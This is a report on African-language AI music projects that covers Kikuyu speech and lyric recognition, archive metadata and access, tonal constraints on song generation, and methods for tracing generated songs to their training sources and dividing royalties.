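Faulty human transcripts may be another cause of the high error rates. Akera and colleagues used software to look for likely causes in the Kikuyu clips with a WER of 40% or more, and it flagged the human transcript in 38.6% of them. It flagged transcripts for noise markers and odd characters, but also for being very short. Short transcripts aren't necessarily wrong, so the share of faulty ones could be lower.

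WER can also make a transcript look worse than it is. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) gives an example in Dholuo, another Kenyan language. The human transcript was "gitero e chiro ka giuso", and the system wrote "gitero e chiro ka gi uso". The only mistake was an extra space, but WER counts this as one word replaced and one added, which is two errors in five words, or 40%. The character error rate is 1 in 23, or about 4%, and zero if spaces don't count.

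Gatere's Kikuyu system shows the same effect on a larger scale. After training on 182 hours, it had a word error rate of 43.0%, but a character error rate of only 7.8% when spaces were ignored. Kikuyu spelling also distinguishes ĩ from i and ũ from u. Some transcripts used other accented letters in place of ĩ and ũ, so Gatere corrected the clear cases and discarded the doubtful ones.

Other recent systems are in the same range. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page *afrihubert kikuyu luhya* describes a model with a WER of 39.9% and a character error rate of 8.8% on Kikuyu, after training that changed about 0.65% of its parameters. The winner of a 2026 competition, described in Hugging Face's *AfriVoices Edge ASR*, averaged 34.8% across six East African languages, including Kikuyu. It runs on four small processor cores with less than 6 gigabytes of memory, so a team could use it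 in a village without internet access and without sending recordings to a company's server. These systems were tested on different recordings, so their scores can't be compared directly.

More speech may not help much. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, trained three models on Kikuyu and five other languages. One of them, MMS, which uses small adapters, improved by only 0.7 percentage points between 150 and 450 hours of speech.

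The kind of recording mattered more. Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of Kikuyu speech about farming to 200 hours of general speech. Whisper's character error rate on farming recordings from a different source fell by as much as 70%. But MMS's error rate fell only on recordings from the same source, from 33% to 21%, and rose from 32% to 56% on those from the different source. Fine-tuning a small adapter on a few singers could similarly make TIMah AI better at those singers and worse at everyone else.

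### Why singing is harder

All these Kikuyu scores are for speech. Singers stretch vowels, spread a syllable over several notes and change the rhythm of words to fit the tune, and instruments often play over their voices. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Kikuyu singing, but tests in other languages give some idea of what to expect.

In *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs*, Frangiadaki, Damianos and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper on Greek, a language it already supports. Its largest version had a WER of 53.6% on songs. Fine-tuning on songs from a collection of just under 20 hours reduced that to 28.4%. Adding an earlier round of training on 37.5 hours of Greek speech reduced it only slightly further, to 27.2%.

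Many of the remaining errors came from the singing. In a sample of 200, about a quarter were wrong word boundaries, often where a singer had stretched a syllable, and another quarter were confusions between similar-sounding words. In one song, "hand" became "old men".

In instrumental passages, where there are no words to transcribe, the decoder may output text that was common in its training data. In *VietLyrics*, Nguyen, Cheng and Soh (2025) found that one system transcribed a passage without vocals as a request to subscribe to a YouTube channel. A speech recogniser trained for Vietnamese had a WER of 38.3% on songs, while a version of Whisper that they fine-tuned on about 570 hours of songs reached 24.6%.

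Traditional Kikuyu songs could be harder still, because a chorus often answers the soloist. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the main collection of Kikuyu speech, which has 754 hours from 1,331 people, about a quarter of it read aloud and the rest spontaneous. Transcribers had to reject any spontaneous recording with more than one speaker, so a model trained on this collection will have had almost no examples of overlapping voices. The collection's speech about farming, health care and banking may also lack old or ceremonial words.

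If the Greek result carries over, 20 hours of transcribed Kikuyu songs would help more than hundreds of extra hours of speech. AfriVoices-KE paid 2,000 Kenyan shillings for each accepted hour of recording and 5,000 for each hour of transcription. At those rates, 20 hours would cost 140,000 shillings, or about $1,080, if the transcription rate is for each hour of audio. Travel, checking and fair fees for a group of singers would add to the cost, and songs are slower to transcribe than speech.

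For an archive, the software doesn't have to be very accurate. It could write a draft for a Kikuyu speaker to correct, ideally someone who knows the song. Until the draft is corrected, a search that accepts near matches could find many misspelled words, since most of the letters are likely to be right. The singers could also point out which mistakes matter most, as farmers did when they tried early Kikuyu and Swahili models on their phones for Microsoft Research's *Paza*.

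### Heritage in Code

Heritage in Code starts from instruments instead of songs. Communities upload and describe recordings, which the team arranges in collections with cultural background. According to Music In Africa, the aim is to build structured datasets that help AI systems recognise and generate African music. This makes it the pilot's most direct response to the data gap.

The archive also has an AI tool that blends the recordings with contemporary music, and Wits says built-in royalty features ensure fair pay for contributors. Neither account explains how the tool works. If it places a recorded phrase over a modern beat, it can list the recordings it used, so the team would know whom to pay. If it instead generates new sound with a model trained on the whole archive, it would have the same limit as the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine, which can't identify whose recordings shaped a sound.

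Blending can also damage the music. To make a traditional instrument fit a pop track, software may stretch its rhythm to a steady beat and shift its pitches to the nearest notes on a piano. A producer might like the result, but it would lose the tuning that the archive was supposed to preserve. An option to adjust the pop track to the instrument would be better, though it is harder to build.

### What a useful record contains

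Existing catalogues were mostly designed to help people find a recording. The entry *Alhamisi* in WissKI Africa Multiple, a German university's database, describes a Swahili song from Kenya. It lists the musicians (Frank Humplick and the Jambo Band), the companies that produced the record, and the location of a copy at the Ghana Broadcasting Corporation. It gives the date as 1 January 1962, which probably just means 1962. The main fields don't mention the instruments, the occasion or the terms of use.

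Even a few words about a song's use can help. *Digging in the African Sound Archive*, by Gimenez Amoros, includes an ILAM recording listed with a title in the original language, a year, a country, the translation "We men have a big pot of beer" and the note "drinking song".

A record for Heritage in Code could be more detailed, as in this invented example for a recording of the nyatiti, an eight-stringed lyre of the Luo people in western Kenya.

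| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Nyatiti, played solo | Connects the name with the sound |
| Technique | Plucked strings, with an iron toe ring tapping the frame | Shows that one person makes both sounds |
| Tuning | The measured pitch of each string | Distinguishes the intended tuning from a badly tuned guitar |
| Rhythm | The time at which each repeat begins | Shows where the pattern starts |
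| Performer, place and date | A named player, Siaya, 3 March 2026 | Gives credit and helps developers keep one player out of both training and test data |
| Occasion | Funeral | Warns a producer who is looking for dance music |
| Recording | Outdoors, on a phone, with a crowd nearby | Helps separate the instrument from its surroundings |
| Permission | The player permits streaming but wants a new request before any AI training | Tells a developer to leave the file out |

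A music generator could learn the plucked pattern and the tapping from the same file without any of this. But nothing would connect them with the word "nyatiti", so a user who typed the name might get a harp or a guitar. A developer could also mistake the taps for a drummer's and remove them with software that separates instruments.

One good record wouldn't be enough, because a model would need nyatiti recordings from many players, places and occasions to learn what they have in common. If every recording came from the same outdoor funeral, the model could learn crowd noise as part of the instrument. Like Kroon's ledger, the permission field can't stop a scraper.

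Software can't yet fill in most of these fields. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a standard set of 50 Western music tags to Vietnamese songs, 95% of the confidence scores were 0.22 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the tags didn't fit the music well. For the nyatiti, the player is the best source and should be paid for the description as well as the performance.

### Open or restricted

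Neither team appears to have published enough for a singer or a developer to know what joining or using its archive would involve.

| | TIMah AI | Heritage in Code |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Kikuyu songs, lyrics, stories and background | Instrumental sounds with metadata and background |
| Size | Not public | Not public |
| Access | Users can explore songs; download rules not public | Communities can upload; rules for listening and downloading not public |
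| Terms for AI training | Not public | Not public |
| Payment | No scheme announced | Royalties, at a rate not yet public |

Africa Is a Country argues for openness on the grounds that "preservation without access is still exclusion". A song on a locked server is as inaccessible to a young Kikuyu speaker in Nairobi as one on a shelf in Mainz. Musicians need access too. The Kenyan sound artist KMRU made the 2023 album *Temporary Stored* partly from old recordings in a Belgian museum.

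But scrapers can also copy an open archive, and careful documentation makes its songs more valuable to them, so the team has more to protect. A scraper that copied TIMah AI would get Kikuyu singing together with its lyrics and meaning, which is much better training data than an untitled video.

Restricting access avoids much of this, but it doesn't close the data gap. The songs could also be lost if the only copies are on the project's server and the project runs out of money.

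As a compromise, AfriVoices-KE requires developers to fill in a request form, and its terms prohibit surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. But the recordings' Creative Commons licence lets anyone share them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The form therefore shows who asked for the first copy but not where later copies went.

That may be acceptable for speech, because the contributors were paid to talk about everyday subjects and consented after being told how the project would use the data. But a ceremonial song may belong to a whole community, and one singer may have no right to release it.

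Open speech data also makes it easier to keep songs restricted. TIMah AI could start with a recogniser trained on AfriVoices-KE or on Google's open WAXAL collection, then fine-tune it privately on its own songs, so it wouldn't have to release them. TNX Africa's *Google adds Kikuyu, Luo languages to AI speech dataset WAXAL* says the collection added Kikuyu in February 2026.

Restricted access seems the better starting point for TIMah AI, because a community can open an archive later but can't recall copies that strangers have made. The team could publish a catalogue and short excerpts, give the full recordings to the singers' communities and let others apply to hear them. The team would also need to keep copies in more than one place.

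Heritage in Code has a harder choice, because it can't improve AI systems unless someone trains on its recordings. It could license them to selected developers and limit what they build and whether they share the data. But a small archive would struggle to check whether a company had followed the terms, and going to court might not help. *Cultural Rhythms at Risk* (Bouaamri and Otike, 2025) lists weak copyright frameworks among the obstacles to preserving African music in open digital collections, along with too little investment and too few specialised archives.

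## Zazi and Bina.ai: tools for making songs in African languages

The other two teams built software that makes new songs. Zazi, by the South African artist Umlilo and the Ghanaian engineer Gideon Gyimah, is for musicians. Bina.ai, by Ehinome Ogbeide from Nigeria and Muhigiri Ashuza Albin from the Democratic Republic of Congo, makes songs and stories for young children. Generating vocals in African languages poses a problem that generating instrumental music doesn't, because in most of these languages the pitch of a syllable is part of the word.

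### What Zazi does

*From beats to bytes*, the university's account of the showcase, calls Zazi a "musical digital twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a software model of a particular machine or building, kept up to date with data from the original. Applied to music, the phrase suggests software that learns one artist's voice and habits. Wits University's page on the teams describes a broader tool that generates stories and visuals as well as music.

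Music In Africa also lists four production functions for Zazi but doesn't explain how it performs them. Most software of this kind works in similar ways.

Stem isolation splits a finished recording into stems, which are parts such as vocals, drums and bass. Developers train a network on mixes they made from separate tracks, so they know what each stem should contain. A common design divides the recording into small cells, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for a fraction of a second, and estimates how much of each cell belongs to the voice. If a cell has a strength of 10 and the network assigns 80% of it to the singer, the vocal stem gets 8 and the accompaniment gets 2. The estimate is least reliable where a voice and a guitar share frequencies. Many separators also have only four outputs, for vocals, drums, bass and everything else, so a guitar and a concertina would end up in the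 same stem.

Voice cloning imitates a particular singer. One method reduces recordings of the singer to a list of numbers describing the voice, then combines that list with lyrics and a tune to generate new singing. Another takes someone else's performance and changes only the timbre, much as the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine turns a saxophone into a choir. The second method keeps the performer's pronunciation, so an isiZulu speaker could sing words that a generator would mispronounce. The team hasn't said which method Zazi uses, or how it checks that the owner of a voice has agreed to the cloning.

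Track merging presumably means combining separate recordings into one song, which usually requires matching their tempo and key. Mastering is the last step, when software adjusts the loudness and the balance of bass and treble so that the song sounds right both on a phone and in a club. Automatic mastering tools often use commercial releases as a reference, and if those are mostly Western pop, the result may not be what a maskandi producer would choose.

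### The maskandi demonstration

At the April showcase, Zazi made a maskandi-inspired track on the spot in response to prompts in more than one language. Maskandi, the Zulu guitar style, developed among migrant workers who left rural homes for South Africa's mines and cities. According to Pooley's *Umaskandi Izibongo*, a song usually opens with a short flourish on guitar or concertina, and then a soloist and chorus alternate. About halfway through, the singer breaks into izibongo, rapid praises somewhere between speech and song. The singer gives a name, a birthplace, a river and a chief, and then usually turns to social comment.

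Such commentary can be risky. In "Imbizo" (1992), the singer Phuzekhemisi attacked the chiefs who collected payments from rural people. The album sold more than 200,000 copies, and somebody burnt down his rural home in retaliation.

The guitar and chorus are probably easier to generate than the praises, which are autobiographical, so a generator has to invent them unless the user supplies the facts. Jonathan Mathenjwa, a guitarist Pooley recorded in 2012, names his headman and the store where he shops. He delivers his praises at nearly seven syllables a second, about twice as fast as he sings, and drops or blends some syllables to fit the guitar. A model trained on such a recording and a tidy written text would learn from words that don't match the sound. Music In Africa mentions only "isiZulu vocal elements" in the demonstration, which could mean a verse with praises or one repeated phrase.

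There is clearly some demand for production tools. Rural musicians have asked Pooley to add drum and bass backing to his recordings of them because they think it improves their chances of getting on the radio.

### When the tune changes the word

About 80% of African languages are tonal, according to *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022). Yorùbá, spoken mainly in south-western Nigeria, has high, middle and low tones. *Towards a Cross-Cultural Theory of Tone-Tune Mapping* (Li, Carter-Ényì and Àìná, 2024) lists five words that differ only in tone. The last column below applies the paper's intervals for setting Yorùbá tones to music. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys.

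| Word | Tones | Meaning | Tune that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| igbá | middle, high | calabash | up 2 to 4 semitones |
| ìgbá | low, high | garden egg (a kind of aubergine) | up 5 semitones or more |
| igba | middle, middle | two hundred | roughly level |
| ìgbà | low, low | time | roughly level |
| igbà | middle, low | climbing rope | down 3 semitones or more |

If a generator sets "garden egg" to a rise of three semitones, the singer sings "calabash" instead. Listeners can often work out the intended word from the rest of the line. They already have to do this to tell "two hundred" from "time", because both words fit the same tune.

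Yorùbá Christians had this problem with imported hymns. By the 1920s they had composed many "native airs", new melodies written to suit the words. J. J. Ransome-Kuti, an Anglican clergyman, recorded 43 of his own songs on a visit to London in 1922. A generator that fits Yorùbá lyrics to melodies learned from English-language pop would cause the same problem again.

The lyrics a user types may not show the tones. isiZulu spelling doesn't mark tone, and a Yorùbá user who leaves out the accents types the same four letters for all five words in the table. The software would have to work out the tones from context before choosing a tune.

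*Automatic Song Translation for Tonal Languages* (2022) describes a system for Mandarin that compares the change in tone from one syllable to the next with the change in pitch between their notes. A Yorùbá version could generate several melodies and reject those whose pitch changes conflict with the tones of the words.

A strict rule would be a mistake, however, because singers don't follow one. According to *Vocal Music under Phoneme-Conditional Analysis* (2026), melody and tone move in parallel more than 90% of the time in Cantonese pop, but the match is much looser in some other traditions. In Afrobeats, Li and colleagues find that Kizz Daniel keeps his Yorùbá highly intelligible, while Àṣàkẹ́ mostly ignores tone in the song they analyse. A model trained on both singers would handle tone inconsistently.

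The loss of meaning may matter less in isiZulu. Some words do change meaning with tone, such as "umfundisi", which can mean "priest" or "teacher". Pooley considers tone crucial for telling such words apart, but Li and colleagues class isiZulu as a language in which tone does relatively little to distinguish meaning. The two views are compatible, since a few ambiguous words don't make a whole song hard to follow. Pooley's own analysis also shows that maskandi singers override speech tones in their praises.

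An isiZulu generator is more likely to have a foreign accent. Pooley explains in *Depressing Melodies* (2018) that certain consonants, including voiced stops and some clicks, involuntarily lower the pitch of the vowel that follows. In the praises in "Imbizo", 67 of 99 syllables fall in pitch and another 11 rise and then fall. A generated voice that held each syllable on a steady note could sound wrong to a Zulu listener even if every word were clear. Automatic pitch correction can cause the same fault in a human recording by flattening these glides.

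Music In Africa reports that Zazi focuses particularly on "African languages and tonal systems". "Tonal systems" could mean speech tones or musical scales, and neither Umlilo nor Gyimah appears to have publicly explained how the software handles either.

### What adapters could do for maskandi

A team with an open model and a small collection of maskandi could train adapters, the small modules that Mehta and colleagues added to frozen versions of MusicGen and Mustango in June 2025. An adapter takes the list of numbers passing from one layer of the model to the next, compresses it, expands it and adds the result to the original list. Compressing 2,000 numbers to 200 and expanding them back takes 2 × 2,000 × 200 = 800,000 parameters, while a full layer connecting 2,000 numbers to 2,000 would need four million.

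The researchers tried three adapter designs on MusicGen. The simplest, which did little more than compress and expand its input, came last for both Hindustani music and Turkish makam. A convolutional adapter, which compares neighbouring moments, did best on Hindustani music, with its short ornaments and slides. A transformer adapter, which can compare moments anywhere in a clip, produced repetitive Hindustani music but did best on makam. The two listeners praised the long phrases and changes of mode in its makam.

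A team relying on the automatic scores would have chosen the wrong model. For makam, Mustango had a better Fréchet audio distance than MusicGen (8.4 against 13.0, where lower is better), but the listeners preferred MusicGen, as they had for Hindustani music. The researchers suspect that Mustango performed poorly because they gave it only text, when it normally receives chords and beats as well.

The best design depended on the tradition, so a maskandi team can't tell from the results which one to use. A maskandi model needs to capture both fine detail, for the falling syllables, and long-range structure, for the order of the sections. That order would be hard to learn from the study's 30-second clips, which are too short to show that the praises come halfway through a song.

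The best adapter size may not be the same either. About 40 million parameters suited 157 to 209 hours of training music, but a team with 20 hours would probably do better starting with a smaller adapter, because a large one could memorise the recordings. Writing the captions would also take local knowledge. The Hindustani set has labels for 200 melodic modes and 26 rhythmic cycles, and captions for a maskandi set might name the regional dance rhythm, the lead instrument and the point where the praises begin.

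The study's biggest gap for Zazi or Bina.ai is language. Its captions could indicate that a clip contained a voice but didn't include the words, so the study offers no evidence that an adapter can teach a model to pronounce isiZulu or follow Yorùbá tones. That would require recordings with accurate lyrics and a model built to sing them.

### Which models are underneath

Neither team has publicly named the models its software uses. Doherty wrote that one group explored vernacular languages in "an integrated AI production platform", which is almost certainly Zazi. "Integrated" may mean that several existing models share one interface. Gyimah has fine-tuned Whisper for African languages. Whisper could turn a spoken idea into text for Zazi, but it can't compose or sing.

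The adapted MusicGen took about three seconds to produce a sample, while Mustango needed about 100 seconds to make ten seconds of audio. A tool that generates a track in front of an audience probably doesn't use anything as slow as Mustango, but it could still use one of many other open or commercial models.

If either tool sends its requests to a foreign commercial generator, it will have the same gaps as that generator, including the poor results for Sub-Saharan styles in the ETH Zurich test. A careful prompt can improve the output, but it can't supply a guitar pattern or a vowel that the model never learned. Adapters need access to the inside of the model, so the team could add them only if the company allowed it. The team would also have to accept the company's prices and timetable. When Suno retires its older models, for example, anything built on them has to change.

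An open model gives a team more control, though not always the right to sell the result. Meta, for example, released MusicGen's parameters for non-commercial use only.

### Bina.ai and what cultural accuracy would take

Bina.ai personalises its songs and stories, which are meant to teach as well as entertain. The public descriptions don't explain what it personalises or list the languages it works in. Ogbeide has run digital strategy for Nigerian stars including Rema and Ayra Starr.

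"African" is too broad a language category for making children's songs. According to UNICEF's *AI in Play* (2026), West and Central Africa alone have more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of them in Nigeria, and many have little data for training AI. A platform that handled a few of these languages well would be more useful to a family than one that claimed to cover them all.

The child's name is the most obvious thing to personalise in a song, and the most important word to get right. Even in the song where Àṣàkẹ́ mostly ignores tone, he correctly sets the tones of his stage name, which was first his mother's name. A Yorùbá child should also hear her name with its proper tones, and the software can't rely on a parent to type the accents that mark them.

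Stories need the same care. Anansi the spider belongs to the Akan of Ghana, while the usual trickster in Yorùbá tales is a tortoise. A language model could easily write a story that puts Anansi in a Yorùbá village, which would sound African to an outsider but odd to a Yorùbá listener. Many folktales also have a sung refrain that the listeners answer, and a plot summary may leave it out. Pooley points to John Blacking's *Venda Children's Songs* (1967), a book that transcribes and analyses about fifty songs from one South African people and connects the music with its social use.

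Mistakes could matter more here than in Zazi. An adult who hears "calabash" instead of "garden egg" can guess what the singer meant, but a three-year-old may be hearing the word for the first time.

A listening test can be simple. Li and colleagues describe one in which Cantonese listeners judged the word for "Tokyo" sung on different repeated notes. Only half of them found it intelligible on one note, but all of them did on several others. Bina.ai's makers could play generated songs to parents without showing the lyrics, ask them to write down what they heard, and have a teacher and a storyteller check the content. They don't appear to have published such a test.

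### Korin AI and Auraa

Other African companies are working on the same problem, including Korin AI, a Lagos start-up that generates songs in African languages and accents. Its name comes from the Yorùbá for "to sing". In OkayAfrica's *This Nigerian Startup is Teaching AI to Sing in African Languages*, co-founder Philip Olajide-Philips, a software developer and former music producer, complains that foreign generators sing Yorùbá or Zulu lyrics with British or American pronunciation. He began by making about 20 advertising jingles in two days, and the first version of Korin drew around 1,500 users.

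Korin has disclosed more about its training data than either Wits team has. Olajide-Philips says Korin doesn't scrape the web. It pays some Nigerian production houses and offers others a share of revenue. It also records volunteers, some of whom are paid while others sign lifetime licences. A lifetime licence is a lot to ask of a volunteer, because a singer's voice could stay in the product long after they have changed their mind. Olajide-Philips admits that Korin has the most data for Nigerian languages and that results in other languages may be less accurate. He hasn't said whether Korin trained its model from scratch or adapted a foreign one.

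Less is known about Auraa, Gift Lubele's South African platform. CGTN's account relies on Lubele's own statements and gives no list of languages, hours of recordings or test results.

Both founders are selling an alternative to the big foreign generators, so their criticism of those generators needs an independent check. One test would be to have Zulu speakers transcribe the same lyrics sung by Korin, Auraa and Suno, without telling them which tool produced each version. But pronunciation may not decide the competition. The Rwandan artist Elvin Cena used Suno to rework a song he didn't like, and OkayAfrica reports that the 30-minute AI version became his biggest hit.

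## Tracing a generated song to its sources and paying for them

According to TechCentral, Goldstuck said at the showcase that "it is not clear whether" technology for tracing a generated song back to the works behind it "can be effectively developed and deployed." Without such technology, payments are often based on market share.

He was more positive about detection. A detector such as Deezer's estimates whether an AI system made a song, but it doesn't identify the musicians the system learned from. A musician who wants to demand a licence needs evidence that a particular recording was in the training data. Looking for that evidence from outside the company is called membership inference. Dividing royalties by use also requires attribution, an estimate of how much each recording influenced a given song, because a recording can be in the training data and have almost no effect on most of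 what the generator produces.

### Checking whether a recording was in the training data

Musicians can usually use a company's music generator but can't inspect its training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, tested whether using the generator is enough to tell if a song was in that data. They expected a generator prompted with a song's description to produce music closer to that song if it had been trained on it.

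To check a song, their software writes a caption for it, gives the caption to the generator and turns both the song and the generated audio into embeddings. A small classifier, trained using other generators whose training data is public, then compares the two embeddings. The researchers used three open models, AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango, and each time trained the classifier on two and tested it on the third.

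With the best of five encoders, the classifier was right 97.1% to 98.6% of the time. It wrongly flagged 0% to 5.5% of the songs that had not been in the training data, compared with 20% to 30% with the worst encoder.

The high accuracy may come mostly from a flaw in the comparison. The songs from the training data were existing recordings, while the researchers generated all the others with AI from matching captions. The classifier could therefore score well by telling ordinary recordings from AI-generated audio. The best encoder, DAC, captures fine acoustic detail, where such differences would show up. The task also seems suspiciously easy, since ten pairs of examples were enough to reach 96.6% accuracy on AudioLDM2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they built the comparison set. They also cite an earlier study of AudioLDM2 that used standard training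 and test recordings and did little better than guessing on single songs.

If the classifier is really detecting AI-generated audio, it would flag almost any field recording of Kikuyu elders, including one that had never been online. A fair test would need human recordings in both classes.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. Suppose a label checks 1,000 songs, of which only ten were in the training data. At the error rates for Stable Audio Open (1.9% false alarms and 1.0% misses), the test would flag all ten but also about 19 others, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

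### How TrueMuse tests attribution

In principle, a developer could measure a recording's influence by retraining the model without it and seeing what changes. Doing this for each of ten million recordings would take ten million training runs, so researchers look for shortcuts. The simplest is to search the training data for recordings that sound like the generated song.

Such a search is hard to check because nobody knows the true sources of a song from a large model. In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) created cases where some of the sources are known. They fine-tuned AudioLDM2, Mustango and Stable Audio Open on one, three or six clips that shared a melody, an instrument, a musician or a genre. A made-up word in the prompt stood for the shared feature, such as "sks" in "a rock song by sks musician". The TrueMuse benchmark contains 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 generated samples.

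The researchers then mixed the source clips with 228,000 unrelated ones and ranked all the clips by similarity to a generated sample. Their main score is the share of source clips that appear in the top ten. If a model learned from three clips and one of them is in the top ten, the score is 33%.

The researchers compared four encoders. The best, a version of MERT, found 40% of the source clips on average, or 44% after they trained a small correction on top of it. DAC, which did best in the membership study, came last with 13%. This fits the suspicion that it had done well there by recognising AI-generated audio.

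The table shows the average results with the correction.

| What the clips shared | Sources found with 3 clips | Sources found with 6 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 47% | 37% |
| Musician | 35% | 21% |
| Genre | 10% | 4% |

These results are far better than chance, which would be well under 0.1%. But they get worse when the number of sources rises from three to six, and a commercial generator is trained on millions. The fine-tuned models trained on their three clips for 1,000 steps, so the output may closely resemble the clips. In a large model, one recording contributes only a tiny part of the training.

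The unrelated clips also made the search easier than it would be in practice. If a company trained a model on thousands of amapiano tracks, one generated amapiano song would have thousands of plausible sources, and the genre results suggest that identifying the right ones would be very hard. TrueMuse also counts only the fine-tuning clips as sources, although the models had already learned from large collections that shaped the output too. A top-ten list doesn't show how much each recording influenced the song, which a royalty system needs.

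### Estimating influence from inside the model

A developer with access to the model can use another shortcut. Training on a recording changes the model's parameters in a certain direction. The developer can calculate that direction and the one that would make a particular generated song more likely. If the two directions are similar, the recording gets a high score for that song.

Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, compared four such methods on a small model of written-out piano music, where they could measure the true effects by retraining. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the best method scored 0.32 and the other three between 0.09 and 0.15. On a larger audio model, some methods returned nearly the same training tracks for every generated song.

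*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines those recurring tracks by splitting each score into three parts. Suppose a training track scores 7 and 5 for two generated gospel songs and 2 and 2 for two rock songs (the numbers are invented). Its average score of 4 is its global influence on everything the model makes. Its average for the gospel songs is 6, so it has an extra group influence of 2 on them. The remaining 1 and −1 are specific to each gospel song. If royalties were based on the raw scores, the track would earn something from the rock songs as well.

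The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic on 30,000 ten-second segments. Global influence accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and the method. Retraining without the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores reduced the likelihood of the generated songs more than retraining without 3,000 random segments, so global influence was not just a measurement error. Those segments had helped the model in general, so there is a case for paying their owners, perhaps with a fixed fee.

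The grouping results are less encouraging for a payment scheme based on genre. When the researchers grouped generated songs by the training tracks that influenced them, the groups matched genres poorly. Much of a generated amapiano song's score may therefore come from recordings that aren't amapiano.

### Dividing R1,000,000

How licence money is divided can affect a small catalogue's income more than the total paid. In this invented example, an AI company pays R1,000,000 for a year's licences. One South African catalogue has 0.5% of the music market and 2,000 of the million licensed songs. Amapiano makes up 8% of the songs users generate, and the attribution system credits the catalogue with half the influence on those songs and none on the rest. Each generated song counts equally.

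| Rule | Calculation | Catalogue receives |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 0.5% of R1,000,000 | R5,000 |
| Equal payment per licensed song | 0.2% of R1,000,000 | R2,000 |
| Measured influence | 8% × 50% of R1,000,000 | R40,000 |
| Measured influence, if 30% of all credit goes to the same few songs from other catalogues | 8% × 50% of R700,000 | R28,000 |
| Measured influence, if the system credits the catalogue with only 10% of amapiano | 8% × 10% of R1,000,000 | R8,000 |

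The catalogue receives eight times as much under measured influence as under market share here because so many users want amapiano. If amapiano were only 0.5% of what they generated, the catalogue would receive R2,500 under measured influence, half of what it would receive under market share. The two rules pay the same when amapiano is 1% of the output.

Musicians could also be paid less if a generator imitates their style poorly. If a user asks for soukous and gets something closer to pop, an accurate attribution system would mostly credit pop recordings, and Congolese musicians would earn little even though the user wanted their style.

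Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether attribution is accurate enough to base payments on. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time, and compared the actual effect of each removal with the estimates from two attribution methods. The methods ranked the catalogues similarly, but the sizes of their scores differed by a factor of about 1,000. A constant factor would cancel out when a company divides a fixed pool of money, but the methods also gave several artists scores with opposite signs, which wouldn't cancel out.

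Their payment model combines a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue that the company attributes to a catalogue. If the errors follow a bell curve, the royalty rate is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares real variation in a catalogue's contribution with the errors in measuring it, and α is higher for musicians who need a steady income. The median SNR was about 0.05. With α at 2, the royalty rate would be about 2.4%, and the fixed fee would have to provide nearly all the income. If the SNR rose to 1, the rate would be 25%.

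At most one of the 22 catalogues had attribution scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second test, with written-out music by 100 artists, none did. The formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is a goal in itself. In this model, a company that cared only about profit would prefer a fixed fee even if attribution were more accurate.

A fixed fee can help a musician who can't wait a year for uncertain royalties. But its size depends on bargaining, and a small African label would have to negotiate without reliable figures for how much the company uses the label's music.

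### When a recording has no registered owner

Zhang and colleagues assume that every catalogue belongs to one distinct payee. Many of the songs that TIMah AI or the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine would collect don't fit that assumption.

Suppose an attribution system credits R10,000 of the pool to field recordings of a Kikuyu ceremonial song. To pay anyone, the company or a royalty society has to match the song to an owner. STIM's *License for AI services*, for example, requires AI companies to include identifiers such as the ISWC, an international code for musical works, in their reports to the Swedish society. An unregistered song would normally have no ISWC.

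The society could hold the R10,000 until somebody claims it, or distribute it among its registered members. If it distributed the money by market share, most would go to large publishers. The song might also be missing from the attribution system's database. If the system always divides 100% of the credit among the works listed there, the song's share would go to registered songs that happen to score well, and the community would have no unclaimed payment to look for.

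Rights in the recording are usually separate from rights in the song, so a collector or archive that owns the recording could be paid while the singers get nothing. Someone could also register an arrangement of the song and claim the community's share. Better attribution would not solve these problems, because it can identify a recording without showing who should be paid for it.

### Who pays by attribution in late 2026

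STIM has gone furthest towards using attribution for payment. In September 2025 it signed its first AI licence with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. Desmarais (2025) reported that Songfox would use Sureel's technology to trace generated songs to their sources so that artists could earn revenue from them.

STIM's own description is more cautious. It divides money for training equally among all the works in the licence, as in the second row of the table. It intends to divide money from generated songs according to attribution, but where that isn't reliable, it will go by how the service used the works in training. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. It does not appear to have published any figures for royalties paid this way.

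Another problem is who owns the attribution software. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes "neutral, third-party" attribution as central to the licence and Sureel as the preferred provider. But Warner Music agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026 (RTTNews, *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*). ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) says Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. Even so, Warner would own both a huge catalogue and the software that calculates how much credit that catalogue gets, so small labels would have good reason to ask for outside audits.

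Other organisations are at an earlier stage. SOCAN, the Canadian rights society, announced a collaboration with the attribution company Musical AI in July 2026. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) notes that the deal doesn't immediately create a royalty system, and SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* calls it an "exploratory relationship".

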